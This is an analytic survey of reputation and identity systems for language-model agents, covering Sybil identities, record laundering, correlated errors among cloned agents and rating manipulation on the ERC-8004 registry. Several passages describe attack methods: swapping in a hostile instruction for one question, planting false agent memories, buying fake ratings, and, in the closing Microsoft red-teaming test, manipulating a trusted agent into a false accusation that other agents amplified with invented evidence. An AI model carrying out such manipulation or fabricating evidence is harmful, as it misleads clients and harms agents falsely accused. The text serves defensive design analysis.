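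The maximum-flow method, for example, treats each rating as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and a member's score is the largest flow that can reach it from the viewer. False identities that only the attacker has rated can receive only what flows through the attacker, so none can score higher than the attacker could have alone. Loiseau lists the method as value-Sybil-proof but not rank-Sybil-proof, while *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes it as both.

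Stannat and colleagues object, more practically, that neither test adds up the scores of all the false identities. If the attacker has a maximum-flow score of 5, each of 100 false identities behind it can also have a score of 5. None ranks above the attacker, but in a system that serves members or counts votes according to their scores, they would have a combined score of 500. Stannat and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which an attacker's total gain cannot grow without limit relative to the honest work it has done. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, likewise aim to limit what Sybil identities gain instead of preventing them altogether.

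Giving some members special trust makes the cold start harder. A newcomer whom no trusted member has rated receives no trust flow, so its score is zero even if it has done good work for others. An honest newcomer and a false identity look the same until a member with standing risks working with one of them.

### Probation

A probation period makes a new identity less valuable because the newcomer must work for a while before the group relies on it. In the earlier calculation, an operator that values each round at 95 per cent of the one before gains by defecting if the defection is worth more than 20 ordinary rounds, provided the group never trusts the operator again. If the operator can return after a probation of ten rounds in which it earns nothing, the threshold drops to 8.6. With 20 rounds of probation the threshold is 13.2, and no length of probation can raise it above 20.

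Honest newcomers suffer the same loss without having defected. At the same discount rate, ten rounds without income reduce a newcomer's expected total earnings by 40 per cent. Friedman and Resnick note that starting newcomers on low stakes is less efficient than having them transfer something to established members, because the value lost through low stakes benefits nobody. Newcomers could instead do ordinary work at a lower price, as new sellers on eBay often had to.

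Probation also deters less if an operator can prepare. The operator can put several identities through probation at once, keep the spares in good standing, and switch to one of them right after a defection. Agents that complete hundreds of small tasks an hour can finish probation quickly if the system counts tasks. If it counts days instead, the operator only has to register the spares early.

### Fees and deposits

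An entry fee raises c in the re-entry condition. Friedman and Resnick point out that the fee itself wastes nothing, since the money only changes hands, but one fee rarely suits everyone. In their example, players stay for ten rounds on average and can expect to earn at most 10 units. Poor players value a unit of money as much as a unit of payoff, while rich players value it at a hundredth as much. The fee must be at least 100 to outweigh a rich player's gain of one unit from defecting, but a poor player will not pay more than 10. The same problem arises when one fee has to suit both a hobbyist who offers one honest agent and an attacker with a $10,000 target.

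A deposit costs honest operators less than a fee, because they get it back. At 5 per cent interest, tying up $10,000 costs $500 a year. The system must hold the deposit until it has received feedback on the agent's last job, or the operator could withdraw the money and disappear before a bad report arrives. Unlike a fee, a deposit also requires someone with the authority to decide that an agent has misbehaved.

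Sybil identities complicate the rules for forfeiting deposits. In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, Chitra, Penna and Schneider studied blockchain networks whose members pledge deposits to guarantee several services. An attacker can split its deposit among many identities, then attack with all of them or with only some. Chitra and colleagues proved that in their model no forfeiture rule prevents both. A designer therefore cannot rely on the forfeiture rule alone to stop operators from splitting their deposits among identities, though deposits can still be useful.

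### Vouching by established agents

An established agent may have information about a newcomer that the system lacks, such as from working with it before. If the agent vouches for the newcomer, the newcomer starts above the usual score. To discourage careless or dishonest vouching, the system can lower the voucher's own score if the newcomer defects. This penalty only deters a voucher that plans to keep using its identity, so an attacker about to abandon an old identity can first use it to vouch for several new ones.

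A stricter rule makes the voucher give the newcomer part of its own credit, so total credit stays the same however many newcomers it supports. This works only if the group's weights are proportional to credit. Under the log-odds rule they are not, and an attacker with 18 good results has a weight of 2.94 under one name but 4.61 if it splits them equally between two. Honest agents also have little reason to give up credit for a newcomer that may take work from them, so the system would have to return the credit, perhaps with a bonus, once the newcomer had proved itself.

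### Entry tests and benchmark scores

A test of ability before entry addresses the problem of honest newcomers who have no record. The 41-question trial described above admits 95 per cent of agents that are right 90 per cent of the time and fewer than 5 per cent of those that are right 70 per cent of the time. But a weaker agent that can retake the test under new names has about an even chance of passing within 15 attempts, so the test needs its own limit on identities and fresh questions each time. An attacker running a strong model will usually pass at the first attempt, because it has every reason to answer correctly.

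A system could skip the test by taking a newcomer's starting score from a public benchmark. If a benchmark result of 90 per cent counts as nine right answers and one wrong one, the newcomer's Beta score starts at 0.83 instead of 0.5. An honest newcomer gets work sooner, but so does an attacker that returns under a new name. In the example with 18 good answers, the attacker's old score falls below the starting score at the third defection instead of the nineteenth if each failure counts once, and at the first if each failure counts ten times.

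The designer can avoid some of this trade-off by using the benchmark only to estimate ability, for instance to decide which kinds of task to offer a newcomer. A separate allowance, like the cap on job size in the earlier example, would limit the damage a newcomer could do. An attacker with an excellent benchmark result would still have to earn its allowance again each time it returned under a new name.

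## What an agent's record is attached to

A track record helps predict an agent's next answer only if the same agent that earned the record gives that answer. The operator of a language-model agent can replace almost everything behind the agent's name while keeping the name. Suppose an agent has given 500 good answers in a row, and its operator then moves it to a cheaper model that is right only 70 per cent of the time. Its Beta score is still 0.998 right after the switch. If nobody reports the change, the score will take almost a thousand more answers, on average, to fall below 0.8. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score starts at 0.92 and takes about six answers to fall below 0.8.

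Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that even careful testing reveals nothing about an agent's future behavior, because a provider can silently swap the model behind an unchanged listing. The provider may only want to save money. The new model may also be better than the old one, and then the agent's past mistakes count against a model that did not make them.

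Hu and colleagues list six parts of an agent that can change: the model's weights, the program that coordinates its steps, its stored memory, its instructions, its tools and the context of the current task. One name may also stand for a group of agents running on different models. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, therefore treats the model's identity and the agent's identity as separate. The model stays the same until someone retrains it, while the agent's configuration may last only for one session or task.

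### The argument that agents cannot support a reputation

Hu and colleagues go further and argue that reputation cannot work for language-model agents at all. Their argument has five steps:

1. Reputation does two jobs. It informs people about a stranger's past conduct, and it rewards good conduct and punishes bad.
2. It can do both only under eight conditions. The rated party must persist, behave consistently over time and deal with others repeatedly. Both it and the community must remember what happened, and others must be able to observe its conduct. Losing reputation must hurt, new identities must be costly, and onlookers must learn from the punishments they see.
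3. People roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body, which persists, suffers and cannot be copied.
4. Language-model agents have no body and nothing that does the same work.
5. An agent's score therefore tells clients little about how it will behave, so its conduct should be constrained in advance instead.

The fourth step carries most of the weight. Hu and colleagues say that agents fall short in four ways:

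- No boundary: an operator can replace any part of the agent, and no single part makes it the same agent as before.
- No consistency: a change of instructions can give the same model a different character. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic.
- No persistence: the model's weights do not change while it works, so a bad rating teaches it nothing. Its stored memory can hold a record of the punishment, but an operator can erase that memory and an attacker can falsify it. One attack that they cite planted false memories with 98 per cent success.
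- No uniqueness: an operator can copy an agent, or delete it and start an identical one within seconds.

Hu and colleagues compare such agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. Courts have never settled which personality state should be held responsible for a crime or bound by a contract. The researchers think agents pose a harder problem because they don't even have a shared body.

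They also argue that scores can do harm. Clients may trust a highly rated agent with more important work than they should, and blame may shift from the agent's operator to a score that nobody is responsible for. A rating system may also look like oversight and so weaken the demand for real limits.

### Three ways to launder a record

Hu and colleagues describe three ways to separate a reputation from the conduct that earned it. In config-swap laundering, the operator changes the configuration behind a trusted name, as in the example with 500 good answers. The operator could add a hostile instruction for one important question and remove it straight afterwards. Anyone who inspected the agent before or after would miss the instruction, so an inspection has to cover the moment when the agent answers.

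Clean-slate laundering is their term for whitewashing, which changes only the name and leaves the configuration alone.

In fork laundering, someone copies a trusted agent, modifies the copy and runs it under another name. The copier does not need access to the original's files. Hu and colleagues cite 2016 work by Tramèr and colleagues, who reproduced machine-learning models using only queries and the models' outputs. That work predates today's language models, which are much larger and harder to reproduce.

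A copy under a new name does not inherit the original's score, so fork laundering does little against a system that attaches scores to names. Hu and colleagues say the copy gains implicit credibility because it behaves like the trusted original. That could help it pass an entry test or persuade a client who compares sample answers, but the copy would still have to build its own record before it could outvote established agents.

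### What prediction requires

Reputation can deter bad behavior and predict future performance, but only deterrence needs an agent that minds being punished. People keep accuracy records for thermometers and weather forecasts, which can't respond to punishment. A group that uses scores only to decide how much each answer should count needs the agents' accuracy to stay roughly the same. Fixed model weights help because an unchanging model is easier to predict than one that learns from every job.

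Hu and colleagues partly accept the distinction. They say that agents cannot support trust that depends on another party's inner commitments, but that reliance on statistical patterns is only "degraded" by changes of model, persona and memory. The second claim is weaker than their conclusion that reputation is structurally inapplicable to agents.

A record can still be useful when an agent's behaviour varies. Suppose an agent is right 90 per cent of the time in a random half of its sessions and 70 per cent of the time in the rest. Its long-run score will be 80 per cent, which is the correct estimate for the next session. The score stops being a good estimate if the mix of sessions changes, especially if an adversary controls the change. Hu and colleagues' evidence for shifting personas mostly concerns tone, character and harmful output, so it does not show how much an agent's accuracy on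 ordinary questions varies.

They answer the objection that models are becoming more stable by arguing that better training may make a persona more stable but does not stop operators from replacing or copying agents. Similarly, they argue that models that keep learning after release might remember a sanction, but their behaviour would also keep changing, which makes their past a poorer guide.

Hu and colleagues answer the objection that human identity is fluid too by arguing that nobody can copy a person, reset one to an earlier state or silently replace one with someone else under the same name. This is a strong argument against scores in an open market, but it is weaker where one developer controls every agent's configuration. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that reputation worked in RepuNet, the system by Ren and colleagues, because its agents had stable identities and configurations and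 faced no attackers.

### Whether the operator can carry the incentives

The second function of reputation, discouraging bad conduct, does require someone with something to lose. That may be the agent's operator, since the company that receives the fees cares about losing future work even though the model does not.

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) distinguish an agent's protocol identity, the identifier that clients see, from its economic identity, the person or company that gains and loses money. Reputation disciplines the operator only if losing the identifier is costly for that person or company. In their model, a better rating and a longer record bring in more business, which makes the identifier more valuable to keep but also increases the amount the operator can steal.

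Suppose an operator earns a 5 per cent fee on the money clients entrust to its agent but could steal 80 per cent of it, and returning under a new name costs $1,000. If clients entrust $500, the operator can steal $400, which is less than the cost of returning. If they entrust $10,000, it can steal $8,000. Subtracting the $1,000 and the $500 fee it would have earned honestly leaves it $6,500 better off, before counting the future business it loses.

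A deposit can remove this gain. If tying up money costs the operator 2 per cent, the formula by Gatta and colleagues gives a deposit of about $6,630, or 66 per cent of the money at risk. This figure leaves out what the operator saves by not doing the work. A smaller deposit may be enough if the operator would lose valuable future business by defecting. Larger deposits make honest work less profitable.

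Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators accountable works for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable, but they expect it to work less well over time. As agents delegate to other agents, the person at the start of the chain may take the blame for conduct they barely understood or controlled. Eventually there may be nobody to blame, for example when one agent creates another, or when an abandoned agent keeps running and pays its own costs. This is a forecast, and clients could slow the trend by refusing to deal with agents that have no identifiable operator.

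Hu and colleagues' reply to another objection supports attaching records to operators. The objection is that companies have reputations even though they have no bodies. They reply that a company's reputation ultimately depends on people who can lose money, lose their jobs or go to prison. An agent's record could depend on such people in the same way. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that product reviews work because manufacturers are liable for defects and their products do not change without notice.

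Hu and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Arbel and colleagues for "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AI systems would run, so that every act by an agent would have a legal owner. Hu and colleagues object that this would reassign liability without making the agent itself accountable. They likewise class large deposits as economic regulation, not reputation. The difference may not matter much to a client who wants either good work or compensation.

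### Binding a record to a configuration

Hu and colleagues propose three measures to limit agents in advance. Cryptography would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, monitoring would compare its actions with a declared specification, and the system would automatically restrict or shut down an agent that deviated. The first measure would repair reputation as much as replace it, since Hu and colleagues want any change of configuration to trigger a "reputation reset". The other two work better for actions, such as an unauthorised payment, than for answers, because a plausible but wrong number doesn't violate a specification.

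Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, built a prototype of this kind of binding. The agent's identifier combines a readable name, the identity of its user, and hashes of its program and settings. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any edit to the file produces a different code. The agent proves its identity in three stages:

1. It proves that its owner is operating it, by comparing a camera image with stored facial data without revealing either.
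2. It proves that its settings match the hash published on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.
3. For every exchange, it proves that the registered program handled the input. Each proof includes a check of the one before, so nobody can remove or reorder exchanges unnoticed.

The third stage covers each exchange, so it addresses the case of an operator who changes the program for a single question. But proving each exchange took about 40 seconds on an ordinary laptop, so proving 500 answers would take more than five hours. Checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second.

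The proofs do not cover the language model itself, which runs on another company's server. They establish which server sent a reply but not which weights produced it. If the program or settings name the model, the identifier changes when the operator switches to another model, but not when the provider puts a different one behind the same service. Developers publish model cards to describe their models, but *AI Identity* notes that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes.

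Designers also have to decide which changes to an agent should end its record, a question Hu and colleagues call the granularity problem and leave open. If memory counts as part of the configuration, an agent that remembers its conversations becomes a new agent after each one. If it doesn't, an attacker can corrupt the memory without affecting the record. Frequent resets also prevent good agents from proving themselves. An agent that gets 20 scored answers a week and has its instructions revised weekly would never reach the 41 needed in the earlier example to tell a good newcomer from a mediocre one.

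Mittal proposes a more flexible arrangement in which each agent publishes a dated claim about its reliability. For example, an agent might claim to be right 91 per cent of the time on a named benchmark with a particular version of its model, and the figure would be valid for 30 days. A new version would invalidate the old evidence and require new tests. Mittal has not measured this in a live system, and the design assumes that agents' identities persist.

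Clients also depend on the operator to report changes to the agent, but they can look for unreported changes with hidden test questions. Suppose an agent used to be right 95 per cent of the time, and the client raises an alarm if the agent misses at least four questions out of 20. If its accuracy has dropped to 70 per cent, the test detects this 89 per cent of the time. If nothing has changed, the false-alarm rate is below 2 per cent. The test doesn't work if the agent can recognise the questions.

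### What proposed identifiers would record

An agent's identifier can hold several kinds of information about it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes three separate tools. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal identity, such as a person or company. Certification provides assurance about the agent's properties and behaviour. An agent ID holds this information for one instance of the agent.

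*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a more detailed list of what a useful identity record contains: the instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, the available tools, the scope and duration of the agent's authority, and the evidence needed to reconstruct its later actions. This would help an investigator find out who was responsible for a harmful payment. However, the list has no separate entry for the underlying model, so the record might not reveal the overnight swap.

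The reputation framework by Chishti and colleagues has a similar gap. For each past result, it records the agent, task, method of verification, outcome, strength of the evidence, time and any later dispute, but not the configuration that produced it. The agent in their example could have completed its 500 debugging tasks on several different models. Adding the version to each entry would let a client count only the results that still apply.

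### Several names with one model behind them

Clone groups create the opposite problem, because several names and records may belong to largely the same agent. Like the identical voters in the earlier example, an exact copy adds no information, so a client gains nothing by hiring one copy to check another.

Real copies are not quite this similar, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the answers are always wrong together. The correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between different models from one family, and 0.47 between models from different families.

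A standard formula turns such figures into a number of independent votes. If n agents have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five agents on one model, with a correlation of 0.68, therefore count as 1.3 independent votes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) found a similar loss when models predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something, such as a web page, on real users. Sixteen votes from one model counted as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

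*TRACE* (2026) concludes that agreement among agents on the same base model is close to uninformative unless outside evidence supports it. *TRACE* presents this as a consequence of a modelling assumption, not as a theorem, and it is slightly too strong as a general rule. A majority vote among these agents can still correct a random error, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

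Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes when judging how sentences relate. On two of its three datasets, the best single model beat the whole panel, and on the third the panel was ahead by 0.2 percentage points. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent for random errors. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did more accurate models.

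The company behind a model is therefore an unreliable guide to its independence from other models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged which of two answers people would prefer, those from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider. Mixing models can still improve accuracy. In *LLMs as a Jury*, panels of different models were 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate on a set of competition maths problems than panels that asked one model repeatedly.

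These problems are harder to manage if operators do not disclose which models they use. MiniRep's cap on clone groups, for example, relies on a registry that lists each agent's model. Zhang and colleagues consider such a registry realistic in a managed market. But if operators fill in the entries and nobody checks them, an attacker can list different models for three clones and get three full votes.

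Comparing errors may expose hidden copies. Kim and colleagues found that when two related Meta models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. If that rate is typical of hidden copies, they would match on all ten of ten shared errors about 74 per cent of the time. Two ordinary models, which match on 60 per cent of shared errors, would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer matched on 99.9 per cent of their shared errors, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

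This test works only if the agents make enough mistakes. Two copies that are right 95 per cent of the time would need at least 200 questions to produce ten shared errors. An attacker could also have its copies give different answers to unimportant questions and matching answers only to important ones.

### Four possible bearers of a record

An agent's track record could be attached to its name, its exact configuration, its underlying model or its operator. Each option helps predict something different and gives an attacker a different way to escape accountability. The last column applies each option to the earlier example of an agent whose operator changes its model overnight.

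| Bearer | What the record helps to predict | How an attacker can escape it | After the overnight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The next answer, if nothing behind the name has changed | Take a new name, or change the agent behind the old one | All 500 good answers still count |
| Exact configuration | Accuracy on similar tasks | Make any small edit | The new configuration has no record |
| Underlying model | General ability and shared errors | Give a well-regarded model hostile instructions | The new model's results from other agents count |
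| Operator | Honesty and care in choosing and running agents | Work through a new company or another person | The operator keeps its record, but the new model's accuracy is uncertain |

A record attached to the agent's exact configuration is the best for predicting accuracy but the worst for discouraging defection. If one extra space in the instructions creates a new identifier, an operator can discard a bad record without changing how the agent behaves. A record attached to the operator follows a dishonest operator from one agent to the next, but it predicts accuracy less well, because a company that has run one excellent agent may still run a poor one.

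A system can use both. It could estimate accuracy from results under the current configuration, with the model's results elsewhere as a starting point, and use the operator's record and deposit to decide how much money or access to risk. After the overnight change, the agent would have to show again that it answers well, but its operator would keep its own record. If the agent defected, the loss would count against everything else the operator runs.

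This arrangement would sometimes be unfair to honest operators, because a record does not always show whether a failure was a defection or an ordinary mistake. An operator that replaces a faulty model should be able to drop that model's errors from its record, but a dishonest operator will claim to have replaced a faulty model too. The system could leave errors on small tasks with the old configuration while counting large losses against the operator, whatever their cause. Insurers treat claims similarly, and the rule gives operators a reason to test a new model before they deploy it under a trusted name.

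Operators can also hide behind new companies, so the record is only as reliable as the check on who they are. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that linking an agent to a legal identity does not require publishing that identity. An intermediary could hold it and disclose it only after serious harm, while clients see a pseudonym that covers all of the operator's agents.

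## A public registry of agent reputations in use

Nearly all the agent reputation systems described so far are proposals or have run only in experiments. ERC-8004, a public standard for recording agents' identities and reputations, has been in use on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026.

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger with identical copies on many computers, so no single company can alter or delete past entries. Anyone can open as many accounts, called addresses, as they like without giving a name. Each new entry costs a small fee. The ledger also stores programs that run the same way for everyone, and ERC-8004 works through such programs. The ERC-8004 programs run on more than twenty networks, including BNB Smart Chain and Base, which have lower fees. Each network keeps its own records.

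### How the registry works

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed the standard to let agents from different organisations find and assess each other without already trusting each other. It has three registries:

- Identity: each agent has a numbered entry that links to a registration file, which gives its name, describes it and lists the services through which others can reach it.
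- Reputation: clients post ratings of the agent.
- Validation: an agent asks a named validator to check a piece of work, for example by doing it again, and the validator answers with a score from 0 to 100.

Only the first two registries are in official use. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, September 2026), a developer's guide, reports that the validation registry was sent back for rework. The ledger therefore holds clients' opinions of agents but no independent checks of the agents' work.

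Any address may rate an agent, except those of the agent's registered owner and operators. The reviewer does not have to register, put up a deposit or show that it hired the agent. A rating consists of a number and up to two tags that identify what the number measures. It can also link to a file with details, such as proof of payment.

The registry has no official score. On request, it averages the ratings from reviewers the client lists, and the client can limit the average to one tag. Clients and outside services have to decide which reviewers to trust, how to detect false identities and how much each rating should count. Singh writes that participants in early discussion of the proposal favoured this design because a single official number would encourage gaming and monopoly.

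### Earlier rules and warnings

The first draft was stricter about who could give feedback. Both parties had to register, and an agent had to authorise a client's feedback when accepting the task. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, let unregistered clients rate agents and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but still required the agent's signed permission. The programs now in use require no permission and accept almost any number as a score, positive or negative.

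An agent can turn away unwanted reviewers if they need its permission, but without that requirement strangers can post false complaints. Neither rule stops an operator from reviewing its own agent through other addresses. According to Ethereum's text, permission only partly reduces spam, Sybil identities can still inflate the reputation of fake agents, and averages are open to such attacks unless the client filters them by reviewer.

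The current programs calculate an average only if the client names at least one reviewer. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a programming library, documents this rule for developers. But the registry also supplies a list of everyone who has rated an agent, so a careless developer can satisfy the rule by submitting the whole list.

### Mostly empty entries

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected the records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026 and found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings.

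| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
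| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 7 per cent of registered agents had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. Xiong and colleagues call these agents functional, but they counted listed services, some of which may not work. They also required each file to have the exact type label, so they may have missed some working agents. More than a quarter of all registrations (49,187) use the same description of a trading agent, word for word or nearly so.

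A company may reserve identities before its agents are ready, so an empty entry is not necessarily dishonest. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that the first 10,000 registrations took less than eight hours and that ten owners held just over half of them.

It is harder to see why anyone would rate an empty entry. At the end of the study, more than a third of the rated agents had no link to a registration file, so a client could not have learned from the registry what those agents did or how to reach them.

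### What the ratings measure

The number in a rating has no fixed meaning. Some reviewers score agents from 0 to 100 and others from 0 to 5. Some enter 1 for yes and 0 for no, and others enter the agent's revenue in dollars. Suppose an agent has two quality ratings of 95 and a rating of 1 that means "reachable". Its unfiltered average is about 64, although all three ratings are favourable. Filtering by tag doesn't always solve this, because reviewers on Ethereum used both the 5-point and the 100-point scale under the tag "review".

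If the scores reflected quality, an agent should score similarly on different networks. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found a correlation of 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The comparison is rough because reviewers on the two networks rate different things. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a combined score across networks, but Xiong and colleagues warn that sharing reputations before each network can protect its own scores from manipulation would spread it from the weakest network to the rest.

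At least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each network came without proof of payment or a link to a task. The reviewers may still have used the agents, since the registry doesn't require this evidence and they may have paid in some other way or used a free service. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment used by x402, a payment system for agents. They found none for 93.8 per cent of reviewers, who had written 94.9 per cent of the ratings. The other reviewers may have paid a different agent from the one they rated.

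Some written reviews also have nothing to do with the agent. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page on a website for browsing the registry, shows an agent on Ethereum with a score of 100 for privacy. The stated reason is "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." Another QuickNode page shows that a different agent, on Base, had received the same score and reason a day earlier.

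### The price of a better average

Xiong and colleagues calculated how many false ratings it takes to lift an agent's average past a threshold. If the agent has n ratings with an average of m, and no rating can exceed 100, the number of top ratings needed to reach a threshold τ (tau) is

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

rounded up to a whole number. Suppose an agent has 20 ratings with an average of 85, and clients trust agents that score at least 90. The existing ratings are 5 points short each, or 100 points in total. A rating of 100 is 10 points above the threshold, so ten of them make up the difference. On Base, ten ratings cost about 2.7 cents in fees. Reaching 95 would take 40 ratings and cost about 11 cents.

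Most agents need fewer top ratings because they have few ratings to begin with, between two and seven on average, depending on the network. One top rating was enough to bring the median agent to 90 on all three networks, and 68 to 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer. The costs in the table are therefore the price of a single rating. A long record gives little protection at these prices. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings. If an agent with that many averaged 80, it would need another 1,552 top ratings to reach 90, which would cost about $4.20 on Base.

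A single rating can raise or lower any agent's average to any target, because the registry doesn't limit ratings to 100. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of (n + 1)τ − nm moves the average to exactly τ. The most-rated agent had an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce it to zero.

Xiong and colleagues compare these costs with the payments that agents on Base received. Among agents with at least one attributable payment, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating, and the mean was $16.74. These small totals do not measure how much an attacker could gain from a false score. The study also did not examine whether manipulated scores had caused anyone to lose money.

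A client that counts only reviewers it already trusts can ignore false ratings from strangers. But a new client does not yet know which reviewers to trust. The standard's designers expected others to build services that rate reviewers, though Xiong and colleagues report that these do not yet exist. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that agents rarely rate each other, so a client would also find few ratings from other agents.

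### Tracing reviewers to a common source of money

A new address usually needs money from another address before it can pay its first fee. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for reviewers that may belong to one party:

1. They identified the address that first sent each reviewer the network's own currency.
2. They followed these payments back to their source. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C both belong to A's group.
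3. They linked groups across networks if the same address had first funded reviewers on more than one.
4. They left out reviewers whose first money came from a program on the ledger, because a shared source of that kind may only reflect how the network works.

This method flagged between 59.2 and 90.6 per cent of reviewers, depending on the network. Cryptocurrency exchanges are the most obvious source of false positives. An exchange may send withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from the same few addresses, which are often ordinary accounts. Xiong and colleagues do not describe any step that excludes these addresses. A company that pays its customers' first fees could also make independent reviewers look connected. The method misses an attacker who funds each address from a different source.

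The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, one address funded 20 reviewers that wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that network. Nearly three quarters of these reviewers' ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a program to fund 80 addresses, so the main count leaves them out. Each of the 80 gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them made no further transactions.

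These reviews are probably not independent, but they are not necessarily fraudulent. A monitoring service that tests thousands of agents automatically would also post many similar ratings from a few addresses. The flagged ratings also didn't always raise agents' scores. Xiong and colleagues recalculated scores without them for agents that also had ratings from other reviewers. The median agent's score rose by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain but fell by 11 on Ethereum, and by 16 for Ethereum agents that offered a service.

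Removing the flagged ratings would leave 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents, or 82 per cent, with no ratings from which to calculate a new score. The true share may be lower if the method flagged many honest reviewers. Counting only ratings that claim proof of payment would not help, because the registry doesn't check these claims. On Base, 92.6 per cent of such ratings came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without evidence.

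### Buying a record instead of earning it

The agent in an earlier example gave 18 good ten-dollar answers before it defected on a $10,000 question. On Base, its operator could instead post 18 favourable ratings from other addresses for about five cents. The agent would not have to be competent, and clients would not get the $180 of good work.

Harsher scoring rules do little against an attacker that can write its own results. In the earlier example with a tenfold penalty, an agent needs 80 good results to make up for one defection, but posting 80 false ones costs about 22 cents on Base. An attacker can also post bad ratings of honest competitors at the same price.

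Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes, which they have not tested:

- Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and add a standard tag for an overall rating.
- Replace the plain average with a median or an average that ignores extreme values, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require proof of a payment or task that others can verify.
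- Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example through a deposit that dishonest reviewers lose.
- Limit the combined influence of all reviewers with the same source of money.

Some of these measures would help much less alone than together. An attacker has to write more than half of an agent's ratings to control the median. Rated agents on Base have 4.3 ratings on average, so about five false ones would often be enough and would cost just over one cent. An operator can also create a genuine payment by hiring its own agent from another address, which costs only the transaction fees because the money comes straight back. A payment is stronger evidence if an outside party keeps some of it. With a 2 per cent commission, faking $10,000 worth of jobs would cost $200. Limiting influence by source of money would hold back careless attackers, but also honest customers of the same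 exchange.

The researchers shared their findings with the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised their paper after the team commented. In September, Singh still described the same open rule for ratings and said the standard was a draft that might change again. A companion proposal, *ERC-8126*, would add a separate standard for verifying agents.

### Selling a record

The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can transfer it to someone else, along with its ratings. Being able to sell the identity gives an operator who is about to retire a reason to keep its record clean to the end. But an attacker could also buy a good record that another operator earned honestly, and use it to defect.

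Liu counted 1,961 identity transfers among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum in roughly two weeks. Many transfers are routine, because some platforms register agents in bulk and then distribute them. One account on Base, linked to the platform Nookplot, received 6,975 new identities and passed on 6,909 of them. Neither Liu nor Xiong and colleagues identify a transfer in which someone bought a reputation.

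A client can look up transfers of an identity on the ledger and discount ratings from before the latest one. This check fails if the seller hands over the secret key that controls the address, because the registered owner stays the same. It also doesn't show whether the owner has replaced the agent behind the identity. An attacker has little reason to buy an honest record while it can forge one for a few cents, so sales of identities will probably matter more if false ratings become expensive.

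### Borrowed standing in Microsoft's tests

An attacker can also use another agent's reputation without buying it. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks that researchers staged on an internal platform, where more than 100 language-model agents acted for individual people. The agents posted in a forum, exchanged messages and traded goods. They voted each other's contributions up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. The agents had been building reputations for weeks before the tests.

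In one test, the attacker manipulated a trusted agent into posting a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then prompted a few other agents to upvote and support the warning. The warning drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Some agents invented further evidence, and one that called the discussion a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted under its own name, so its reputation was not at risk.

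The manipulated agent had not planned to betray anyone, so this was closer to a takeover than to a trust-then-defect attack. Microsoft Research does not report what happened when an agent with no reputation made the same claim, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the agent's reputation and how much from the votes and comments that followed.

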